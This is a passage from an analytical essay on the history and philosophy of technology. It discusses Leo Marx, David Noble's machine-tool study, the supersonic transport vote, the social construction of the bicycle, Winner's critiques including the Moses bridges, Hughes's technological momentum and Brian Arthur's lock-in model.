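He traces the problem to the history of the word. In *Technology* (2010), a revision of a 1997 essay, he points out that "technology" originally meant the study of the practical arts. It came to mean the arts themselves only around 1900 in America, and became popular in the 1930s. Before that, people spoke of machines and inventions. Those words seemed inadequate once the typical new invention was something like a railway, which needed stations, signals, trained workers, a large corporation and standard time zones as well as locomotives. "Technology" was vague enough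 to cover all of it.

Leo Marx thought the word "technology" was so vague that it was nearly useless for explaining anything. If car technology includes the factories and the dealers, it is hard to say why it shouldn't also include the roads, the mines and the oil industry. With all of these included, so much of society is part of the technology that it makes little sense to ask how the technology affects society. He made the same complaint about Ellul's definition of technique in the original essay, *Technology* (1997).

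He thought the word "technology" was politically dangerous because it takes the place of the people who decide. He called it a "surrogate agent" and a mask for those actually responsible. Most technologies are private property, so their owners, corporate managers and government officials make the important decisions about how to use them. Citizens who hear that technology is changing their lives are less likely to ask which of these people is responsible, and more likely to feel powerless.

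One of his examples is the claim that the mechanical cotton picker transformed southern agriculture and set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern American cities. He has good reason to object, because the migration began around the time of the First World War, some thirty years before farmers used the machine widely. The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev estimated in 1986 that higher wages elsewhere explained about four-fifths of the decline in hand-picking, and cheaper machines about one-fifth.

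Leo Marx shows that the migration resulted from people's decisions. Landowners bought machines, northern employers hired workers, and several million people separately decided to move. No landowner or employer planned the migration as a whole, but Marx sometimes writes as though these decisions also showed that some of the people involved controlled the result.

The same difficulty goes back to Karl Marx's analysis of commodities, which the philosopher György Lukács developed into the concept of reification. Marx argued that prices and markets are relations between people, although they look like relations between things. A weaver who understands this may stop thinking of the market as a natural force, but she will still lose her income if the price of cloth falls, because she can't change the price by herself.

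Winner's main argument holds up fairly well against the objection. His account of drift doesn't hide who is acting because, as he insists, people are present throughout, buying snowmobiles, building power stations and studying for tests. The objection is stronger where he writes that a "system" controls its market or its regulators. Leo Marx is right that a reader of those passages should ask which managers are exercising that control.

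### Noble and the machine tools

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble tried to find out who had made the decisions when American manufacturers automated machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. Before automation, a skilled machinist read the drawing, set the speed and depth of each cut and guided the tool by hand, so he had considerable influence over the pace of work.

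After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to control machine tools automatically. In record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms worked on in the late 1940s, a machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on tape. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat them. In numerical control, a programmer calculated the path of the cutting tool from the drawing and coded it on punched tape. Record-playback still depended on the machinist's skill, whereas engineers designed numerical control to do without it.

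Numerical control had a wealthy backer in the US Air Force, which wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves and cared less about the cost. In 1949 it awarded a contract to John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who brought in engineers from MIT. They demonstrated a working machine in 1952. When manufacturers hesitated to buy the machines, the Air Force paid for more than a hundred of them for its contractors' factories. Record-playback had no comparable backer, and General Electric did not pursue it.

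Noble argued that managers also preferred numerical control because it promised to take decisions away from the shop floor. Machinists had long limited their output, partly because working faster could lead managers to cut their pay per piece. American industry had just gone through a huge wave of strikes in 1945 and 1946. Managers would still have needed the cooperation of the machinist who made the tape for record-playback, but they hoped numerical control would let an engineer in an office set the pace and a less skilled worker watch the machine.

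On the shop floor, tools wore down, pieces of metal varied and the tapes contained mistakes, so an unattended machine could ruin an expensive part. Managers still needed operators who knew when to slow the machine down or stop it. In the late 1960s, managers at General Electric's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, began an experiment that gave operators more responsibility for running the automated machines. Noble concluded that the managers later ended it because it threatened their authority, even though parts of it had gone well.

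If Noble is right, Ellul's automatism fails here. The Air Force paid to develop one of the two methods, and managers had their own reasons for wanting it, so nobody compared the two on equal terms and merely recorded which was more efficient. Heilbroner's position is less vulnerable because he had already said that machines reflect relations at work.

Noble's evidence has several weaknesses, one of them technical. Record-playback needed a machinist to cut the first part by hand, and some of the curved surfaces the Air Force wanted could not easily be cut that way, so there would have been nothing suitable to record. Changing a design also meant making another part, whereas a programmer could alter the numbers. Noble answered that most machine shops made simpler things. That is fair, but it doesn't show that record-playback would have been cheaper for them, because nobody developed it far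 enough for a proper comparison.

His evidence about motives is also hard to interpret. Much of it comes from what managers and engineers told him or wrote at the time, including in trade journals. It shows that many of them hoped to gain power over machinists, but not that they would have rejected numerical control if it had offered only lower costs. The two motives also overlap, since a manager who can set a faster pace makes parts more cheaply.

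Other researchers questioned whether numerical control generally deskilled workers. The sociologist Bryn Jones reported in 1982 that its effect on skills in British engineering plants varied with the product, the unions and how managers organised the work. A year later Arndt Sorge and colleagues reported that German factories with computer-controlled machine tools let machinists do some of the programming more often than British ones did. These findings weaken Noble's account of numerical control as a means of dominating workers, but they also count against strong determinism, because managers with similar machines organised the work differently.

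### The supersonic transport

The managers in Noble's study chose between two kinds of automation. Critics can cite the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding in 1971, as an example of people refusing a technology outright.

President Kennedy announced the project in 1963, partly because Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. The government was to pay most of the development costs, and Boeing won the competition to build the aircraft at the end of 1966. By then officials had some idea of how the public might react. In 1964 military jets had flown over Oklahoma City for six months, producing more than 1,200 sonic booms. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. Other opponents doubted that the aircraft would pay for itself.

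President Nixon supported the project, but the House of Representatives narrowly voted against it in March 1971, and the Senate followed on 24 March by 51 votes to 46. The House reversed its decision in May, but the Senate refused again. If three senators in the majority had switched sides in March, the Senate would have supported the project, so the outcome plausibly did depend on who held office.

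The vote refutes the claim that nobody can stop a large technical project once a government and a major manufacturer have committed to it. It also shows that campaigners and legislators can resist an argument from international competition, since the British, French and Soviets were flying supersonic airliners by then.

It is much weaker evidence that people control technology in general. Congress declined to pay for the aircraft but did not forbid it, and Boeing chose not to continue with its own money. Airlines could already buy the Boeing 747, which carried far more passengers at a lower cost per seat. A follower of Ellul could therefore say, as with Concorde's retirement, that the more efficient aircraft won. The costs and the votes both went against the aircraft, so this case cannot show which mattered more.

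American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. This ban is a better example of refusal because it applied even to airlines that could have made money from such flights. It lasted for decades, but in 2025 President Trump ordered the regulators to repeal it.

The United States also lost very little by refusing. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and their makers never recovered the development costs. Hanks and Hanks describe a case where refusing became dangerous. While Japan was largely isolated, its rulers restricted firearms, which they thought undermined the samurai. They resumed arms production in the nineteenth century, when foreign powers seemed to threaten the country. The restriction was never complete, since villagers kept guns to protect their crops from animals. Still, as with the separate Texan electricity network, refusing was easier while there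 was little to lose by it.

The supersonic transport is also an unrepresentative case. It was a single project that needed public money every year, so its opponents knew whom to persuade and when. Most technical changes never come to a vote. To judge how often people can refuse a technology, a researcher would need to know how many they tried and failed to stop, and how many spread before anyone thought to object.

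### Did the people who decided have an alternative?

Defenders of Ellul and Winner can accept that people made these decisions and still ask how much choice they had. According to Hanks and Hanks, a technical system's constraints guide even the engineers, managers and politicians who run it. An Air Force officer in 1950 who needed complicated parts for faster jets could not have waited for someone to find a method that machinists liked. A contractor who refused the new machines might have lost his contracts.

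This reply is reasonable, but people can use it too freely. One of Hanks and Hanks's examples is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, in which Congress limited how much the owners of a nuclear power station would have to pay after an accident. Without the limit, insurance would have been prohibitively expensive. They present the act as a case of large-scale technology overriding social resistance. It seems at least as natural to say that nuclear power had failed an ordinary commercial test and Congress chose to rescue it. Legislators could have left the companies to pay for their own insurance, and many would probably have kept burning coal.

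The most useful evidence for telling a real choice from one that existed only on paper would be a fair trial of the alternative. If some machine shops had received as much help with record-playback as the Air Force gave to numerical control, and had still lost money on it, the defenders would have a much better case. Numerical control's eventual success is not enough evidence, because the Air Force paid for years of improvements to it. By the time other buyers compared prices, it had gained what Thomas Hughes called technological momentum.

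It would also help to know what happened to firms that kept their older methods. If they went bankrupt while similar firms that automated survived, the pressure to automate was real. If they stayed in business for decades, the managers who said they had no choice were probably exaggerating. Company records could show whether managers compared the costs of both methods before deciding or looked for figures afterwards. Comparing organisations with different owners would also be informative, since a workers' cooperative has no obvious reason to want power over its own machinists. If cooperatives facing the same competition had also put programming in a separate office, Noble's explanation would look much weaker.

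Later developments partly answer this question for machine tools. In the 1970s manufacturers began to build small computers into the controls, so that a machinist could enter or correct a program at the machine. Japanese firms sold relatively simple and cheap versions to small workshops, including many in the United States. This doesn't prove that American managers had a good alternative in 1950, because microprocessors weren't yet available. By 1980 they had one, and those who still kept machinists away from programming could no longer say that the technology required it.

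## The social construction of technology and Winner's reply, 1984–1999

In his history of machine tools, David Noble asked who had chosen between two ways of automating a lathe. In the 1980s sociologists developed this kind of inquiry into a general method, the social construction of technology, which explains the form and success of artefacts by the meanings social groups give them and the negotiations between those groups. Its best-known statement is *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), by Trevor Pinch, a British sociologist who had studied disputes among physicists, and Wiebe Bijker, a Dutch sociologist with an engineering degree.

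### Success as the thing to explain

Pinch and Bijker took their starting rule from the sociology of science, where David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way. For example, physicists accepted X-rays but rejected N-rays, a kind of radiation that a French physicist thought he had found in 1903. Bloor wanted the same sort of explanation for both, without appealing to the fact that only X-rays exist. Pinch and Bijker likewise refused to explain a machine's success by saying that it worked, because people first had to agree on what counted as working.

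One of their examples is Bakelite, an early plastic. For about ten years after Leo Baekeland published his process in 1909, hardly anyone treated Bakelite as a marvel, and its prospects got worse during the First World War. In 1918 surplus war supplies of phenol, one of its ingredients, flooded the market and made Bakelite cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker suggest that it might never have become important otherwise, though histories of plastics often begin with its excellent properties, as if these explained everything that followed.

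This is a useful warning against hindsight, but Bakelite's properties still mattered. Cheap phenol would not have helped a resin that crumbled. The phenol surplus explains why Bakelite succeeded when it did, but manufacturers wanted it partly because it was hard and resisted heat.

### Groups, meanings and problems

A researcher using the method first identifies the relevant social groups. Each consists of people or organisations that attach the same meaning to an artefact, whether or not they use it. For the bicycle, Pinch and Bijker include the "anti-cyclists". A clergyman who toured by bicycle reported that people threw stones at him and pushed sticks into his wheels, especially when he rode through a village just after school. Pinch and Bijker also treat women as a separate group, because women were supposed to ride tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle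 was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if it was her only way to get to church.

The researcher then lists the problems each group has with the artefact and the solutions people proposed. A difficulty counts as a problem only if some group sees it as one. Solutions need not be technical. If a woman could not ride a high bicycle in a skirt, a maker could change the frame, or her neighbours could come to accept women wearing trousers.

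Interpretive flexibility means that groups understand the same artefact differently, and that these differences lead to different designs. It ends with closure, when the relevant groups no longer see a problem, even if nobody has solved it in the ordinary sense. As this happens, one version of the artefact stabilises, meaning people come to take its features for granted. A rough sign of stabilisation is that they can mention the artefact without explaining which kind they mean.

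### The high-wheeler

The standard bicycle of the 1870s and early 1880s was the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals were fixed directly to a large front wheel, so one turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference. If the wheel has diameter *d* and the rider pedals *n* turns a minute, the speed is

*v* = π × *d* × *n*

Riders who wanted to go faster without pedalling faster needed a bigger wheel. At 60 pedal turns a minute, a 40-inch wheel gives about 11.5 kilometres an hour and a 56-inch wheel about 16.

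Most riders were young men with money and nerve who rode for sport. They saw the Ordinary as a fast machine that took daring to ride, so makers built it with ever larger front wheels. One of the last such models was the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, which had a 56-inch wheel.

Women and older men saw the same bicycle as dangerous. Riders sat almost directly above the centre of the front wheel, so a stone could throw them over the handlebars. Makers who wanted these customers lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front. Their attempts produced the Xtraordinary of 1878, the Facile of 1879 and Harry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a chain driving the rear wheel. Pinch and Bijker conclude that there were really two high-wheelers, the macho one and the unsafe one, and that each led to different designs.

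The Bicyclette, which in hindsight looks like the step between the Ordinary and the modern bicycle, was a commercial failure. Some of the modified high-wheelers that now look like oddities went into commercial production, and people at the time saw them as serious rivals.

Pinch and Bijker also describe the invention of the safety bicycle as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898, rather than the event of a single year. They mention 1884 as the conventional date, though many histories prefer 1885, when John Kemp Starley introduced his Rover. At the start of the process, people saw a wide range of bicycles and tricycles. By the end, they took it for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

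### The air tyre

John Boyd Dunlop, a Scottish vet working in Belfast, patented his air tyre in 1888. According to the Online Bicycle Museum's *Pneumatic Tyre Patents*, he had first tried it on his young son's tricycle. He meant it to cure vibration, which was much worse on small wheels than on large ones.

The sporting riders of high-wheelers therefore had no use for the air tyre. Most engineers disliked it too, and the general public found the "sausage tyre" funny. A review of a cycle exhibition predicted that the tyres would be hard to keep inflated, said they reportedly slipped on muddy roads, and thought their ugliness alone would keep them out of general use. Other makers dealt with vibration by putting springs in the frame or saddle, and they were still selling spring frames in 1896.

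Willie Hume, the captain of a Belfast cycling club, was one of the first to buy a bicycle with the new air tyres, and he won on them in May 1889. In Pinch and Bijker's account, spectators laughed when the tyre first appeared on a racing track and stopped when it outpaced every rival. Officials soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable head start, and before long every serious racer rode a low bicycle with air tyres.

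Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. The racers accepted the tyre because it solved a problem they already had, how to go faster, and not because anyone had persuaded them to worry about vibration. In rhetorical closure, someone simply announces that a problem no longer exists. An advertisement for the Facile promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its rider still sat dangerously high and far forward.

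British championship records support the general story but show a slightly more gradual change. The cyclists' union held its first championships for safety bicycles in 1889, and in 1890 a single rider on air tyres won all the safety championships. The union continued to hold championships for Ordinaries until 1892, when hardly anyone entered, and dropped them in 1893.

Air tyres alone also can't explain why low bicycles won, since the high-wheeled Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had them too. The chain probably mattered at least as much. If the front chainwheel has twice as many teeth as the rear sprocket, a 28-inch wheel turns twice for each turn of the pedals and travels as far as a 56-inch wheel turned directly by the pedals. The chain therefore let makers build fast bicycles at a safe height.

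Pinch and Bijker explain how racers and the public came to accept the tyre, but not why the engineers changed their minds, which they say is another story. The engineers had objected on technical grounds, so their reasons for accepting it would show better than anyone else's how much the tyre's performance mattered. The cycling historian Nick Clayton later criticised the accuracy of the bicycle history, and Bijker and Pinch published a defence.

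### Can efficiency choose?

The bicycle case suggests an objection to automatism, Ellul's claim that efficiency makes the choice. It is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a high-wheeler scores 8 out of 10 for speed and 2 for safety, while a lower model scores 5 and 7. A buyer gives speed a weight *w* and safety the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The high-wheeler is the better choice for that buyer if

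8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*)

which is true when *w* is greater than 0.625. A young racer might give speed a weight of 0.8, and his grandmother might give it 0.2. They will buy different machines, and neither has made a mistake. Nothing in the calculation tells them what *w* should be, so efficiency cannot choose between the designs until somebody has decided how much each quality matters.

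Ellul could answer that competition decides, since a racer who prefers comfort will lose to one who prefers speed. But this holds only for people who enter races, and someone has to decide what the race will test. Pinch and Bijker point out that racing a bicycle on a track may not show how it performs on ordinary roads.

However, the objection is weaker when one design is both the fastest and the safest, a case they don't discuss. Suppose that a chain-driven bicycle with air tyres scores 9 for speed and 8 for safety. It then beats both older designs whatever the value of *w*, so the racer and his grandmother will both prefer it. Something like this seems to have happened in the early 1890s. The new bicycle still looked odd to some people and its tyres could puncture, but few riders rejected it for either reason. The case therefore counts strongly against automatism in the 1880s, when each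 design was better at something, but much less in the 1890s.

Later events again count against Ellul. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure rode a recumbent bicycle, on which the rider leans back with his feet in front of him, and broke an almost twenty-year-old record for the distance ridden in an hour. The following year the international cycling union adopted a definition of a racing bicycle that excluded recumbents. Officials kept the old design even though everyone had agreed on the measure and a faster design had won by it. It's hard to know how much the ban mattered outside racing, because recumbents are also awkward in traffic and on steep hills.

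### Feenberg and the Minitel

*Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* names Winner among the critics of the new approach and Andrew Feenberg among those who tried to build on it. Feenberg, an American philosopher who studied with Herbert Marcuse, describes his position in *Critical Constructivism* as a political philosophy of technology that combines detailed studies of particular designs with a wider criticism of technological civilisation. He draws on Marxist studies of work and on the Frankfurt School, the group of German social theorists to which Marcuse belonged.

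The argument starts from underdetermination, the idea that technical reasons usually leave several workable designs open. Klein and Kleinman write in *The Social Construction of Technology* that whatever design results could have been different. Feenberg concludes that something other than technical reasoning must determine which design is chosen, usually the interests of those who take part in the design. Engineers then write the choice into their standards and later treat it as purely technical. Feenberg calls such a standard a technical code.

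Feenberg's example is the steamboat boiler. Between 1816 and 1852, explosions on American steamboats killed or injured several thousand people, while owners resisted safety rules because of the cost. Congress eventually imposed effective standards. Thicker walls and safety valves became part of what engineers meant by a boiler, and nobody now thinks of them as making it less efficient. Feenberg infers that bringing more people into design need not make technology less efficient, because their interests can change what counts as efficient. That seems right for boilers, though the owners did pay more, and passengers presumably covered part of the extra cost through higher fares.

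Feenberg's best-known case of users changing a system is the Minitel, a small terminal that the French state telephone company gave to households from the early 1980s. The planners wanted to replace paper telephone directories and distribute information such as train times. In 1982 users of an experimental service in Strasbourg began using a facility for technical messages to chat with each other. Commercial services copied the idea, and anonymous conversation, much of it flirtatious, became one of the main uses of the network. In 1985 the network broke down from too much traffic. Feenberg concludes that users had turned a system for information into one for communication.

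The Minitel is good evidence against the view that planners and experts settle everything before the public gets involved, but it is weaker evidence of public control. The users could not redesign the terminal, and they needed the cooperation of a telephone company that earned money from every minute of chat. If the messages had cost the company money, it could have stopped them. The users in Strasbourg didn't choose the national result either. They wanted to talk to each other, and the practice spread because other people imitated them, which makes the case look much like Winner's drift, though with a better outcome. Unlike the snowmobile, the Minitel had an owner who could turn it off, and the company did so in 2012.

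### Winner opens the black box

Winner first presented his criticisms at a philosophers' conference in Puerto Rico in 1991, in a talk that Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, recalls as "somewhat provocative". He published them in 1993 as "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". A black box is a device that people describe only by its inputs and outputs. Winner agreed that sociologists should look inside, and he praised the precision of their case studies, but he thought they had left out most of what made technology worth studying.

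Winner complained above all that the social constructivists explained in detail how a design came about but showed little interest in how it affected the people who lived with it. The bicycle study does end about when the safety bicycle becomes a standard product. A study of the consequences would have to examine how cycling changed women's independence, or where people could afford to live and work.

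Constructivists later did more work of this kind, including Ronald Kline and Pinch's 1996 study of cars in the rural United States. Farmers jacked up their cars and used the engines to drive washing machines and farm equipment, although manufacturers had sold the cars for transport. Kline and Pinch also examined how the car affected relations between men and women on farms. Their study answers part of Winner's complaint and shows that people can reopen the meaning of a design after it has stabilised. But farmers largely gave up these uses once they had tractors and electricity, so temporarily reopening the design did not give them lasting influence over it.

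Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant. He compared constructivists to the pluralists he had criticised in 1977, since both could overlook people who never took part in the decisions. But Pinch and Bijker's method does not require a group to be powerful, and they could reply that they had included women who were discouraged from riding and villagers who hated bicycles.

According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, researchers find groups by looking for people who mention the artefact in the same way, so they can miss groups who have said nothing about it. The air tyre, for example, helped to create an enormous demand for rubber. In the 1890s, agents of King Leopold's Congo Free State met some of this demand by forcing villagers to collect wild rubber, taking hostages and killing many who resisted. Most of these villagers had probably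 never seen a bicycle, so they would not appear in a study of what bicycles meant to people, even though the tyre's success affected them far more than it affected bicycle racers. Winner doesn't use this example, but it supports his complaints that the approach neglects the consequences of technology and leaves out some of the groups affected.

Winner also objected that constructivists looked only at the immediate needs and interests of particular groups, and so could miss deeper conditions, such as class structure or a culture's long-standing faith in technical progress, that shape every group's options in advance. Pinch and Bijker had partly anticipated this objection. They planned a third stage of research that would connect artefacts with wider society and politics, but in 1984 they only suggested how to do it. In a 1995 book Bijker added the idea of a technological frame, the shared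 goals, theories and test procedures that guide how a group thinks about an artefact.

Some sympathetic readers also thought the original version was incomplete. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether it deals adequately with conflict between groups, and adds an account of the wider society in which mountain bikes appeared. Klein and Kleinman call the approach "agency-centered", meaning it explains events mainly by what groups do. Winner was largely right about this gap in the early work, and later constructivists treated it as something to fix.

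Finally, Winner objected that constructivists avoided moral judgement. If they only record that one group sees a power station as progress and another as a threat, they give nobody a reason to support either. Bijker replied in a 1993 article that the academic study of technology had been a necessary detour, and that its results could now serve political purposes. A historian who shows that a design could have been different weakens the claim that there is no alternative.

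A researcher can also be neutral about why a machine succeeded and still take a position on whether it does any good, just as a doctor can explain how a disease spread without favouring the disease. But knowing that another design was possible doesn't establish that it would have been better, and the method gives no standard for deciding. Winner's account of drift doesn't give one either. It explains how Skolt families lost their herds, but anyone who thinks the loss was unjust needs a further argument about what people owe one another.

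### The low bridges

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), Winner argued that designers can settle a political issue through the way they design a physical thing. His most famous example, which critics questioned, was the parkways of Long Island. Robert Moses, New York's leading builder of public works, had put up about two hundred low bridges there, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had kept the bridges low to discourage buses, and with them poor and black people, from reaching places such as Jones Beach.

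Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts*, called this a parable that people had repeated until it became almost unassailable, and concluded that it "turns out to be counterfactual". Buses could reach the beach by other roads. The authorities also barred buses and other commercial vehicles from the parkways, so the bridges weren't needed to keep them out. Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, placed the story among the "urban legends" of their field. Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999) that he had not set out to disprove Winner's account of Moses.

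The dispute involves two separate questions, what Moses intended and what the bridges did. Caro's evidence for the intention came largely from one of Moses's close associates. In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella added measurements showing that bridges on one of Moses's main Long Island parkways were on average more than a foot lower than those on comparable parkways north of the city. This makes the intention more believable but doesn't prove it. The claim about the effect is much weaker, because poor people without cars faced other obstacles and buses had other routes.

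Besides the Moses case, Winner's argument rests on Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago, where managers in the 1880s installed moulding machines that cost about $500,000 and made worse castings at a higher cost. According to Winner, the managers wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union, and they abandoned the machines once the union was gone. Like Noble's machine tools, this case counts against the idea that efficiency always decides which technology is adopted, although the factory kept the inefficient machines for only three years.

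Winner also gives the example of the tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. Winner notes that nobody claims the researchers wanted this. He thinks that agricultural research had favoured large farms for so long that its results usually favoured them too. Another cause was that at the end of 1964 Congress ended a programme that had brought in Mexican farmworkers, which gave growers a strong reason to mechanise quickly.

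### Where the two accounts really conflict

The two sides were usually explaining different things, so much of their disagreement was only apparent. Pinch and Bijker explain how people settle on a design, while Winner's concept of reverse adaptation concerns what happens afterwards. Even if bicycle makers had negotiated over every part of the safety bicycle, a later generation could still have come to judge its towns by how well they suited bicycles. Winner called his approach a complement to theories of how society shapes technology, not a replacement for them.

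The bicycle case shows that the design could have turned out differently, but not that anyone was in control. No group planned the design of 1898. Dunlop wanted comfort, racers wanted speed, makers wanted customers, and the standard bicycle came out of these efforts over nineteen years. Few people had reason to object to the result. The case gives constructivists a good argument against inevitability, but it is also consistent with a loss of control without a controller.

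Winner and the constructivists disagree about where the groups' meanings come from. Constructivists explain an artefact by what people want from it. If reverse adaptation is common, people want those things partly because of earlier artefacts, so an explanation that starts with their wishes leaves out an earlier cause. Suppose a town chooses a new road because its residents value fast driving. A constructivist can explain the road by that preference, while Winner would ask whether the residents valued fast driving before they depended on cars.

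Constructivists and Winner also disagree about how easily people can reopen a settled design. Constructivists expect a group with a new problem to challenge it, as the users of the Minitel did. Winner expects that many such challenges will never begin, because people have learned to want what the system supplies. A lack of protest doesn't show who is right, since residents who have adapted to a road behave much like residents who are simply happy with it.

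A historian could make some progress by checking whether a group held its standard before the technology arrived. For the air tyre, the answer depends on how far back one looks. Racing cyclists wanted speed well before 1888, so the tyre did not give them that aim, and on this evidence their acceptance of it was not reverse adaptation. But British athletes had held an annual bicycle championship only since 1871. Before bicycles existed, nobody could have wanted to win a bicycle race, although people had wanted to win races on foot and on horseback.

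## Momentum, lock-in and competition as mechanisms, 1983–2015

People may leave a settled design alone because they have learned to want it, as Winner expected, but they may also want to change it and each stand to lose too much by doing so. From 1983, a historian, several economists and a political scientist tried to explain the loss of control over technology by ordinary causes such as past investment, compatibility and competition.

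### Electric power and technological momentum

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the American historian Thomas Hughes compared the early electricity supply of Chicago, Berlin and London. Engineers in all three cities had access to much the same equipment, but politics shaped these young systems at least as much as engineering did. In Chicago, Samuel Insull bought up his competitors and ran one large private company. In Berlin, a private company worked closely with the city government. In London, Parliament and the local authorities protected small suppliers so effectively that in the 1910s the city had about 65 of them, using ten different frequencies.

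Hughes thought that a technological system mostly shapes society, rather than being shaped by it, once it matures. As an electricity system grows, companies invest in power stations, universities train engineers to run them, and customers buy motors that suit the local supply. All of them would lose something if the system changed, and Hughes called the resulting resistance technological momentum. He took the term from physics because a mature system has mass, in its equipment and trained staff, as well as a rate of growth and a direction. But he denied that such a system ever becomes autonomous, because people can still change its direction with enough effort.

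New York's electricity supply shows how long old equipment can last. Thomas Edison opened a power station there in 1882 that supplied direct current, which he could deliver economically only within about a mile. Engineers could send alternating current much further, and by the mid-1890s most of them preferred it. But the companies kept their direct-current networks and installed converters so that new alternating-current stations could supply them. The local utility disconnected its last direct-current customers only in 2007. Very few were left by then, so the old investment had slowed the change without preventing it.

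Hughes had first used the idea of momentum in a 1969 article about the German chemical industry. Around the time of the First World War, engineers at BASF learned to make ammonia, an ingredient of fertilisers and explosives, by combining gases at very high pressure. After the war they looked for other uses for their expensive plants and rare skill, and made methanol and later petrol from coal. When the price of oil collapsed, their petrol cost far more than imported petrol. In December 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had merged into, signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed the price of its petrol. Hughes thought the earlier investment helped explain why the firm signed.

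This resembles Winner's account of organisations that look for a new mission, but Hughes gives a clearer reason: the plants and skills had only a few uses. The managers still had a choice, since they could have closed the plant and accepted the loss, and a government that was not preparing for war might not have rescued them.

Momentum also helps explain why late control is so expensive in Collingridge's dilemma. Evidence that mature systems are no harder to redirect than young ones would count against the idea. Hughes noted that American carmakers moved to smaller cars after the 1973 oil embargo, under combined pressure from customers, regulators and foreign competitors. He could say that it took all this pressure to overcome the momentum, but he gave no way to measure momentum in advance, so it is too easy to say afterwards that a system that changed had little of it. The concept also does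 not distinguish a utility that cannot afford to change from one whose managers would rather not, a difference that matters when judging who is in control.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

While Hughes described systems that people had already built, the economist Brian Arthur asked how one technology comes to dominate when several would do the job. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) argued that accidents can commit an economy to one technology, and that the result may be inefficient and hard to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies. In this state, called lock-in, earlier adoptions make it too costly to switch to an alternative, even a better one. According to IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where Arthur worked on the idea, the idea challenged economic orthodoxy so much that he needed six years and 14 rewrites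 to publish it in an academic journal.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose immediately and keep the choice. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person also gains from every earlier adoption of the same technology, for instance because its makers have had more practice. For any one person, the payoffs are

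payoff from A = *a* + *r* × *n*(A)

payoff from B = *b* + *r* × *n*(B)

Here *a* and *b* are what the technologies are worth to that person when nobody else has them, *n*(A) and *n*(B) are how many people have already adopted each, and *r* is the gain from each earlier adopter.

Suppose a woman prefers technology B to technology A by 6 units, and each earlier adoption of a technology raises its value to her by 2. She will still choose A if it leads by more than 3 adopters, because 2 × *n*(A) is then greater than 2 × *n*(B) + 6. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the general rule that she switches to A when its lead exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*r*, where *a* and *b* are the values she places on A and B before counting other adopters, and *r* is the value each adoption adds.

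Suppose also that the people who prefer A do so by 6 units. While neither technology leads by more than 3, everyone follows their own taste. The two types arrive in random order, so A's lead rises or falls by one each time, like a coin toss. Once A is 4 ahead, people who prefer B choose A as well, so every new arrival adds to A's lead and nobody chooses B again. The reverse happens if B gets 4 ahead.

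One of the two is certain to get that far ahead eventually. From any position where the contest is still open, seven people in a row who prefer A are enough to settle it, and the chance that the next seven all do is 1 in 128. If people keep arriving, such a run will eventually occur unless the contest is settled first. If A and B start level, the contest takes 16 arrivals on average to settle and each has an even chance of winning, so somebody who knew everyone's tastes but not the order of arrival could not predict the winner.

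The result depends on each adoption making the technology more attractive. An earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), contrasted this with hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. When two technologies become less attractive with use, new adopters avoid the leader, and the two share the market. Both can also survive if the gains from further adoption eventually level off.

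### How a worse technology can win

With the numbers above, neither technology is better overall. Suppose instead that people who prefer A do so by only 2 units, while the others still prefer B by 6. The average adopter would then be 2 units better off if everyone used B than if everyone used A. B is more likely to win, because it needs a lead of only 2 adopters to attract A's supporters, while A needs a lead of 4 to attract B's. But A still wins one time in three.

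Arthur's 1989 article also has an example in which the worse technology always wins. Everyone has the same tastes, but B improves faster with use than A does. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces the payoffs, some of which are these:

| Earlier adoptions of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because it offers a payoff of 10, while B offers 4. That choice makes A slightly better for the second person, who also chooses it, as does everyone after that. After 90 adoptions, a newcomer gets 19 from A, although B would have given 31 if the earlier adopters had chosen it instead. Each person chose the better option available at the time.

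Arthur's adopters choose whichever method compares best, as in Ellul's automatism, but they don't necessarily end up with the most efficient one. The model therefore supports Ellul's view that careful individual choices can add up to a result nobody chose, but undermines his belief that efficiency determines the result.

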